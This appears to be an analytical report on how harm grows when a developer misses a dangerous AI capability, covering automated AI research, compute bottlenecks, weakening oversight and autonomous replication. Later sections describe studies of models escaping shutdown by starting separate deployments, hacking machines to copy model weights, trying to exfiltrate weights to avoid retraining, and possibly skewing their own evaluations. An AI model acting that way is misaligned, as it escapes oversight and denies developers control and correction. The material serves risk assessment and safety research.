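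When R is above 1, the leads grow and the error compounds, but more slowly in this example than with the four-month doubling assumed earlier. A lead doubles about every nine months at R = 3 and every 28 months at R = 1.5. Starting from 1 unit of harm a month, a year's delay causes about 20 units of harm at R = 3 and 14 at R = 1.5, compared with 12 if harm stays steady. If a false positive causes 3 units of harm, the break-even probability is 13% at R = 3 and 18% at R = 1.5, compared with 20% for steady harm. So if R is only slightly above 1, compounding gives a developer little extra reason for caution when the delay is one year. It gives a much stronger reason if R is high, if rounds of the loop are short or if the mistake lasts for years.

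The harm from a missed research capability may grow more slowly than the company's research progress, at least until the gains spread to broader capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the world outside the company. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. A company could then become much faster at optimising its training code while its models' other abilities improved at close to the usual pace.

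R can also change between the mistake and its discovery. If the productivity gain from each ECI point keeps rising, a false negative that begins with R at 0.56 could start to compound before anyone notices it, and the leads already in place would grow along with the new ones. R can fall again as a research approach runs out of easy improvements. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises a little above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches a level he labels artificial general intelligence. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years instead of 24, because the capability already gained remains after the amplification ends. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, and no measurements yet show which values are realistic.

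## Limits set by computing power and experiments

The most serious objection to compounding is that research needs more than researchers, human or artificial. A company has to test an idea before relying on it, and testing an idea about training usually means training a model, which takes chips. A company that starts using a model whose research ability it has missed gains researchers within days, but new chips can take years. If its existing chips are already busy, the extra ideas have to wait to be tested, and the loop weakens.

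Experiments already use most of the computing power spent on research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing power in 2024. This total is approximate because it comes from documents that OpenAI prepared for investors before the year was over. Only about a tenth of the money paid for final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking 23% of the money at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These budgets show that companies value experiments highly, but not whether better researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

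### How easily labour replaces experiments

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human and AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a lack of experiments with more research labour. If σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other.

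Suppose K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, so output is also 1. Labour then rises tenfold while computing power stays fixed. With σ = 2, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3. With σ = 0.5, it is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.00 |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double output. The ceiling is much higher if σ is only slightly below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The ceiling is lower if experiments already take a larger share of the research budget. If they take two-thirds instead of half, the same σ allows progress to be only about eight times as fast.

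In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ affects the loop once AI can do everything a human researcher does. In the previous section, fully automated research accelerated if a, the response of progress to extra labour, was greater than b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The same condition applies if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of a counts, so a × (1 − γ) must be greater than b. If σ is below 1, AI labour cannot sustain an acceleration. Progress would accelerate only if ideas were getting easier to find, and in that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

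Even the middle case can stop the loop. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put computing power's share at about two-thirds, which cuts the return to research by two-thirds, to below 1. Some growth models leave this limit out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly sets aside shortages of computing power for both experiments and training, so its conditions for an explosion apply only where neither shortage matters.

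### Two opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research they want to do. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, such a company raises its computing power per employee by σ%. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the size of training runs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

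In their first specification, K is computing power, and σ is estimated at 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if it can replace staff. In the second specification, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as one would expect if staff cannot replace them. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the model does not allow negative values). With the equal weights used in the table, a tenfold rise in labour would multiply output by 4.6 under the first estimate and add nothing under the second.

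Neither specification is clearly right. If plain computing power were the correct measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but it changes σ completely. The second specification has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant throughout their data, so the regression cannot show how companies responded to changes in it. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

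Epoch AI's figures make the one-third assumption look doubtful, since OpenAI's other research spending in 2024 was about nine times what it spent on final runs. The same error every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would. The first estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 0.89 to 2.77 in five robustness checks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the lowest value, which comes from calculating the price of computing power differently, is below the dividing line at 1.

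Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some experts expected acceleration and others expected a plateau. Their assumptions about how AI research works differed so much that the same evidence could support both views, so even good data might not end the disagreement.

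### Training runs, data and working in parallel

Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. Epoch AI suggests that a few such improvements may account for much of the measured progress in efficiency. But companies may have found these because they were building ever larger models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

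A shortage of good training data could also hold back progress, though AI labour can ease it more readily than it can ease a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in the first stage of training gives a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help produce data for later stages. An employee of a leading AI company told Toner's workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

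Even a company with plenty of chips would have to wait for results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticizes standard growth models for letting progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Each step of a training run depends on the steps before it, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not make any single run much faster. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their improvements. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, which makes duplication more likely.

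Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and experiment logs instantly, so a company may be able to use far more AI researchers at once than human ones. After that jump, progress would depend on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining work improve. One early measurement suggests that the returns to extra AI labour can fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour continued to produce improvements. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents might get further.

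### Getting more out of the same chips

Researchers can save computing power by testing ideas on small models. Whitfill and Wu note that if an experiment a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many. Running more experiments raises output, but computing power becomes less of a bottleneck over time only if AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Josephson, in a guest essay for Epoch AI, says the central disagreement is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If the benefits of many improvements appear only at large scale, researchers will miss them in small experiments.

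AI might also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best result became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the example with σ = 0.5, an improvement of that size in every experiment would raise the ceiling on output from 2 to 4.6. It would also ease Trammell's problem, because the test measures chip time on experiments run one after another.

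The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. In what they call naive extrapolations, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that if the same trend held inside a fully automated company, the loop would be self-sustaining over most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

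There are good reasons to doubt that the trend carries over. The tasks have quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small gain, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The test also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't measure whether AI can decide which problems are worth the computing power.

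In one comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI labour could substitute for experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true effect.

Better algorithms free computing power too. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. But the new method also makes the company's largest training run more effective. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers must test ideas at the scale of that run, they can do no more tests than before.

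### Buying more chips

More capable AI can earn money that pays for more computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Developers can sometimes rent existing chips instead of waiting for new factories. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

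Leading AI developers cannot expand their computing power indefinitely by renting. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so these developers have room to take a larger share. Beyond that, the whole industry would have to build faster, and it already invests nearly $1 trillion a year. Construction also faces local resistance, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

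This route is probably slow for a missed research capability. A model that only employees use brings in no revenue of its own, and the products it helps build take time to reach customers. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for chips in advance, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the leading companies' spending relies on such investment. But investors who don't know about the capability can't respond to it directly.

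### When a bottleneck makes the error bounded

A bottleneck can cap the extra research. Suppose a missed ability doubles a company's research output but can never raise it further. The company pulls ahead at first, then reaches harder problems sooner and loses its speed advantage. With Cunningham and colleagues' return to research of 1, its algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at twice what it would otherwise have been. Efficiency usually triples each year, so this is a lead of about seven and a half months. If harm per month depends on the lead, it also levels off, and the error is bounded. The eventual harm could still be very large, since a ceiling of 30 times normal research output would allow a lead of about three years of ordinary progress.

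A bottleneck that only slows growth does not limit how large the error can become. Trammell describes a case in which the tools for working in parallel improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of AI researchers. The explosion still happens, but later. Slow experiments have a similar effect because they lengthen each round of the loop. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.5, a lead would take 39 months to double instead of 28 if each round took a year instead of six months. The error would still compound, but the developer would have more time to notice it.

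If the bottleneck pushes the reproduction number below 1, the loop stops and the error is bounded. In another of Trammell's cases, the tools for parallel work improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation then makes progress permanently faster but does not keep accelerating it, so the lead grows by the same amount every month. If monthly harm is proportional to the lead, total harm grows roughly with the square of the delay. The error is then not bounded, but over a long delay it grows much more slowly than harm that keeps doubling.

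A developer may not be able to tell from early results which of these cases it faces. With equal weights on labour and computing power, a tenfold rise in labour multiplies output by 2.8 if σ is 0.83 and by 3.2 if σ is 1, a difference that would be very hard to measure inside a company. A thousandfold rise multiplies output by about 10 if σ is 0.83, which is a third of the way to its ceiling, and by about 32 if σ is 1, where output has no ceiling.

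## How a missed capability can weaken the checks on later models

A shortage of chips can keep AI from speeding up its own development, but a company can still hand AI more of the work. If the company thinks a model is weaker than it is, it will tend to give the model wider access and check its output less closely. The model may then write code, tests and safety research that the company uses on its successor. If that work makes the successor's abilities easier to miss, one false negative makes another more likely, even if progress doesn't speed up.

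*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. A missed capability can widen this gap. A more capable model produces more work for people to check and can do more with its access, so the company needs more oversight, but its mistaken finding suggests that it needs less and may lead it to provide less.

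A false negative doesn't remove safeguards that exist for other reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold. The opposite finding would have required a level of security that the company already applied and a written case showing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing unwanted goals. Anthropic chose to write a report on those risks anyway, so that its compliance didn't depend on that difficult judgement.

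Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe shared the concern that human oversight would decline as AI took on more research, but they disagreed about how far automation would go. If some tasks resist automation, or progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, researchers stay closely involved and have more chances to notice a mistake. If each gain brings the next one sooner, people may end up understanding almost nothing of the process. Automation could also spread widely while progress levels off early, so oversight could weaken without any acceleration. Some participants also worried that AI systems with unwanted goals might turn automated research to their own ends, a concern that Toner and colleagues call more speculative. A missed ability can weaken oversight even if AI systems have no such goals, because an ordinary bug in a scoring program can also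 hide an ability.

### Less understanding and more to review

The best evidence that people understand less when AI does the work comes from outside the leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. But these developers were learning an unfamiliar tool, and experienced researchers may lose less understanding.

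The evidence from inside the companies is mostly what staff say. Anthropic warned in its Opus 4.6 system card that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. Large programs were too big for any one person to remember long before AI wrote them, so this isn't alarming in itself, but it becomes a problem if there are important parts that nobody understands.

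The growth in output is better documented. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But for review, the amount of code matters more than its value. An engineer with eight times as much code to check in the same hours could spend only an eighth as long on each line.

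Bodkin and colleagues measured code review directly in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI use, about the same share as before. But by June 2026 reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with traces of AI use, and 46% as many on the rest.

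Fewer comments could mean that reviewers pay less attention, that the code is better, or that automated tools catch problems first. The large fall in comments on changes without traces of AI makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI authorship, although some of those changes probably involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. Anthropic also reports, from internal figures, that its staff correct Claude less and less often, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them.

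### Tests that a model helps to build or grade

A model can also affect the tests used to evaluate it. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own capabilities in this way. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. That reason applies only to deliberate interference. A model could also distort the results by accident, for example by repairing a scoring program in a way that makes it reject correct answers.

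Models also do much of the grading. Toner and colleagues report that developers use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data, carry out safety training and mark solutions to problems. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks rely on another Claude to judge success. A blog commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complains that most of that card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. The link between AI involvement and missed thresholds is still only an argument, because none of this shows that such involvement has ever caused a developer to miss one.

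### When one miss makes the next more likely

Suppose a company has a 30% chance of missing an ability in each of three successive models. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose a miss weakens the checks on the next model, so the chance of missing the ability rises to 50% after one miss and 70% after two. The chance of missing it in all three is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 10.5%, nearly four times as high.

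| Models missed in a row | Independent misses | Each miss weakens the next check | Tests weak from the start at half of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 10.5% | 6.3% |

The right-hand column shows why a run of misses wouldn't prove that one miss had caused another. Half of the companies in that column have poor tests that miss 50% of the time, and the other half have good tests that miss 10% of the time. Among companies that have already missed one model, 43% miss the next, but only because most of them had poor tests all along. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar companies that gave the missed model different amounts of work on its successor. Nobody has done this, and the 50% and 70% in the example are invented.

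When one miss makes the next more likely, the company also takes longer to detect the ability. If misses are independent, a company that misses the ability once misses it in an average of 1.4 models in a row, including the first. If they are dependent and the chance of another miss stays at 70% after the second miss, the average is 2.7. With a new model every two months, the ability goes unnoticed for about five months instead of three.

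This feedback has a limit, because the chance of a miss cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a company misses the capability in every new model, keeps all the models in use, and each adds the same amount of harm per month. Monthly harm then rises by the same amount with each new model, and total harm grows with roughly the square of the delay in detection. It would grow faster only if each missed model did more harm than the one before, for example because it was more capable or had wider access.

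### Measuring the oversight gap

Companies could look for weakening checks without knowing whether they had misjudged a model. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation, AI progress and oversight, including these:

| Measure | What the company records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its monitoring catches a model that testers have told to interfere with research in a sealed environment | Doesn't show whether a model would interfere without being told to |
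| Defect retrospectives | How much AI-made work has faults, how long staff took to find them and how closely people had reviewed it | Misses faults that nobody finds |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases in which an AI system tried to interfere with research | Undercounts attempts that escape detection |
| Researcher time | How much of the working day goes on reviewing AI output | Doesn't show how good the review is |
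| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |

Defect retrospectives track the oversight gap most directly. If faults became more common while people reviewed AI work as closely as before, a company would know that it needed more oversight, whatever its capability tests had found. But Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take companies the most effort. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval are among the easiest measures to start with. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, similarly proposes in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* judging oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

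Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures do not specify a level at which a company must act. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures on how their staff use AI in research, but neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits.

### Asking staff to explain their own work

In Bodkin and colleagues' alternative, the comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The audit has a built-in limit, which is that staff don't have to explain why a trained model behaves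 as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. These rules don't depend on a capability finding, so they would still apply after a false negative.

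A company would need relatively few audits to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of its research would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. The calculation assumes failures are independent, so 17 audits of a single team would reveal little about the rest of the company. It also assumes the auditors can tell real understanding from hasty preparation.

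No company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that their grading rules are immature. Outside auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Because the audits test understanding rather than correctness, a team could explain a capability test clearly and still not see that it was too easy.

### Better reviewers, outside evaluators and easier recognition

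Stronger models can also help reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI review system. In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. Both results come from the company that sells the system, and the test covered only bugs that people had eventually found. Still, they show that checking does not have to decrease as AI does more of the work. A model whose ability the company has missed may also be a better reviewer than the company expects, but it will help less if it reviews code written by copies of itself, since copies tend to miss the same errors.

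Outside evaluators could help even more, provided that their mistakes are independent of the developer's. Suppose an evaluator misses half of the models that the developer misses. In the example with weakening checks, the chance that three models in a row go undetected falls from 10.5% to 1.3%. But an evaluator who relies on the developer's scores or test software will tend to repeat its errors, and a short visit leaves little time to work without them. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* criticises Anthropic for giving outside testers only days. Access is improving, as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic shows. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

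A later, stronger model should also be easier to recognise. If its greater ability halved the chance of each later miss, the chances of missing the three models would be 30%, 25% and 35%, and the company would miss all three only 2.6% of the time. That is slightly less than if the misses were independent, so easier recognition could fully offset the weaker checks. This requires tests that still have room to measure the extra ability, and most of Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer did by the time of Opus 4.6.

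A finding that rests on comparison with an older model, like the one on Claude Sonnet 5, also repeats any mistake made about the older model. A much stronger successor would end this chain of comparisons because it would clearly outperform the older model. The company would then have to recheck the code, data and tests that earlier models had produced. Bodkin and colleagues note that flaws that have already passed into a trained model are expensive to fix because the company has to train the model again.

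## Whether harm from undetected autonomous replication stays bounded

A missed research capability takes effect as soon as a company's staff use the model, but a missed ability to replicate can go unused for months because the model runs on machines that its developer controls and can switch off. The second error can compound only once an agent has left those machines and started copying itself elsewhere.

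### The four parts of replication

To replicate, an AI agent must get model weights, get machines to run them on, make a working copy and survive attempts to remove it. Getting the weights is a serious obstacle when a company keeps them closed and guarded, but anyone can download those of an open-weight model. The agent can rent machines, which often requires an identity check, or hack into someone else's.

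Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count a copy only if it has the same functions as the original and can run without it. Many agents would fail this test. An agent built on a closed model sends its requests to the model provider's servers, so the provider could stop every copy of the agent's program at once.

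If an agent completed each of the four parts half the time, and the results were independent, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. If it improved to 90% on each part, that figure would rise to about 66%. A developer that saw middling scores on the separate parts could easily underestimate how soon an agent could complete all four.

### What an escape changes

Suppose a missed ability creates a 1% chance of escape each month, and a quarter of escapes lead to a lasting line of copies. The chance of a lasting line is then 0.25% a month, or about 3% over a year. So far the risk resembles that from a missed biological capability.

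Whether the error compounds depends on what the developer would have done if it had known the model could replicate. If nobody would have removed the copies any faster, each month the error lasts adds the same expected harm, and the error is bounded even though the copies multiply. But a developer that knows its model can replicate can check whether weights have been copied outside its systems, cancel the passwords and keys an agent has taken, and tell cloud companies what to look for. It has much less reason to do any of this if it thinks the model can't replicate, so the copies have more time to multiply and the error compounds.

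### Copies made and copies removed

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a replicating agent as a lineage that lasts as long as at least one copy survives. The paper's condition for lasting is that the agent makes new copies faster than people take them down.

A birth-and-removal model, of the kind biologists use for small populations, shows what this condition does and doesn't guarantee. Let each copy make λ new copies a day on average, and let people remove each copy at a rate of μ a day. The average number of copies, N, then changes as

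dN/dt = (λ − μ)N

If each copy makes an average of 0.2 new copies a day and 15% of copies are removed each day, the number of copies, N, grows by about 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured either outside a laboratory.

The average hides a great deal of luck. A line that starts with one copy ends immediately if somebody removes that copy before it makes another. Let q be the chance that such a line eventually dies out. Either the next event is a removal, or the copy makes a second one and both of the resulting lines have to die out. So

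q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

When λ is larger than μ, the solution is q = μ/λ, which is 0.75 here. Three out of four single-copy escapes would die out even though conditions favour growth. If five copies got out at once, the probability that all their lines would die out is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. Four separate single-copy escapes would all die out about a third of the time, and a developer that had seen only these early escapes might wrongly conclude that its models couldn't spread.

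Copies also need chips, and the supply that an agent can reach is limited. If there is room for K copies, and copying slows as the room fills up, the equation becomes

dN/dt = λN(1 − N/K) − μN

The number of copies now levels off at K × (1 − μ/λ), which is a quarter of K in the example. With room for 10,000 copies, it would settle at 2,500. A line that starts from one copy and grows at the average rate would take about five months to reach half that number. If harm per month is proportional to the number of copies, it levels off too. The error therefore compounds for the first several months, and after that it grows in proportion to the delay.

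Replication that levels off may still be hard to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by Stix and colleagues in which a severe loss of control is "bounded" if people can easily interrupt it and "strict" if it is hard to interrupt. A line of copies that held steady at 2,500 for years could be a strict loss of control and still be a bounded error in the sense used here.

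### Tests of the separate parts

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of these groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at the later stages of replication, which involve copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access.

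The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, similarly concluded that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

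Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the whole copying process but gave the agent access to the target device from the start. They ran 32 AI systems ten times each, and 11 of them produced a working, separate copy at least once. Success rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers used mostly open-weight models, since a closed model can't produce an independent copy without its weights. Their result shows that fairly ordinary models could install and start a copy by early 2025, but not that they could have found a machine by themselves.

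*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports a test of something closer to surviving removal. The team ran 21 model variants as services on a test cluster, a group of machines managed together, and told each model to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down running copies. Most models responded by starting more copies in the same place, where the process could shut them down again. A model succeeded only if it set up a separate deployment that the process didn't affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, but 14 of the 21 variants never did.

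The instructions in this test didn't mention replication, but adding copies is a normal way to keep a service running, so the result is weak evidence of any wish to survive. Every copy stayed inside one cluster, which its operator could have shut down. The models that copied most weren't always the ones that escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash over-replicated in 80% of runs but completed the escape in only 20%. An agent like that would use a lot of computing power and be fairly easy to find.

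### From hacking a machine to running on it

The strongest result so far comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. The researchers told agents to break into a second machine and set up a working model there. They gave each target machine one easy flaw and no defences. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because their developers held the weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

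| Model | Release | Runs in which the model refused | Other runs | Other runs that produced a working copy of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

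All three Claude models almost always got into the target. The older ones usually failed later, when moving the weights or getting the copy to answer requests. Opus 4 moved the weights in only 8 of 36 runs, while Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 but got a working copy in only 6. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, which shows how quickly the whole process can start working once a model can complete the step where it usually failed.

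Qwen models also copied their own weights. The best of them, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, that model spread from a single instruction through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine. The researchers then stopped it. They had set up all four machines and told the agents where to find the next target.

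These conditions affect λ in the birth-and-removal model. In a separate series of tests with a larger Qwen model, copies set up by an earlier agent made a further copy in 9% of runs on the second machine and 6% on the third. At 6%, an agent would need three to four suitable targets a day to make 0.2 copies a day. A successful copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, so copying time wouldn't be the limit. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding machines on the internet with suitable chips and weak enough security, but they didn't test this.

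They also measured only whether models can replicate when told to. Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Greenblatt and co-authors, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reports no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests. A model's tendency to replicate seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a test in the wrong situation could miss it.

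Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", their weakest category. The two studies they assessed for it conflicted, and their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the later models that produced Palisade's higher figures. They also point out that better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, because the most realistic test would be to release a replicating agent on the internet and see whether anyone could remove it.

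Developers have given replication less weight in their safety frameworks. Air and colleagues note that the ability to replicate no longer triggers a set of Anthropic's safeguards or holds up OpenAI's releases, so a developer might never have to state formally whether a model has it.

### Why the harm might stay bounded

One reason is the size of the weights, which took up about 119 gigabytes in Palisade's main tests and are probably much larger for the leading closed models. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources required. He was more worried about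 criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary hacking.

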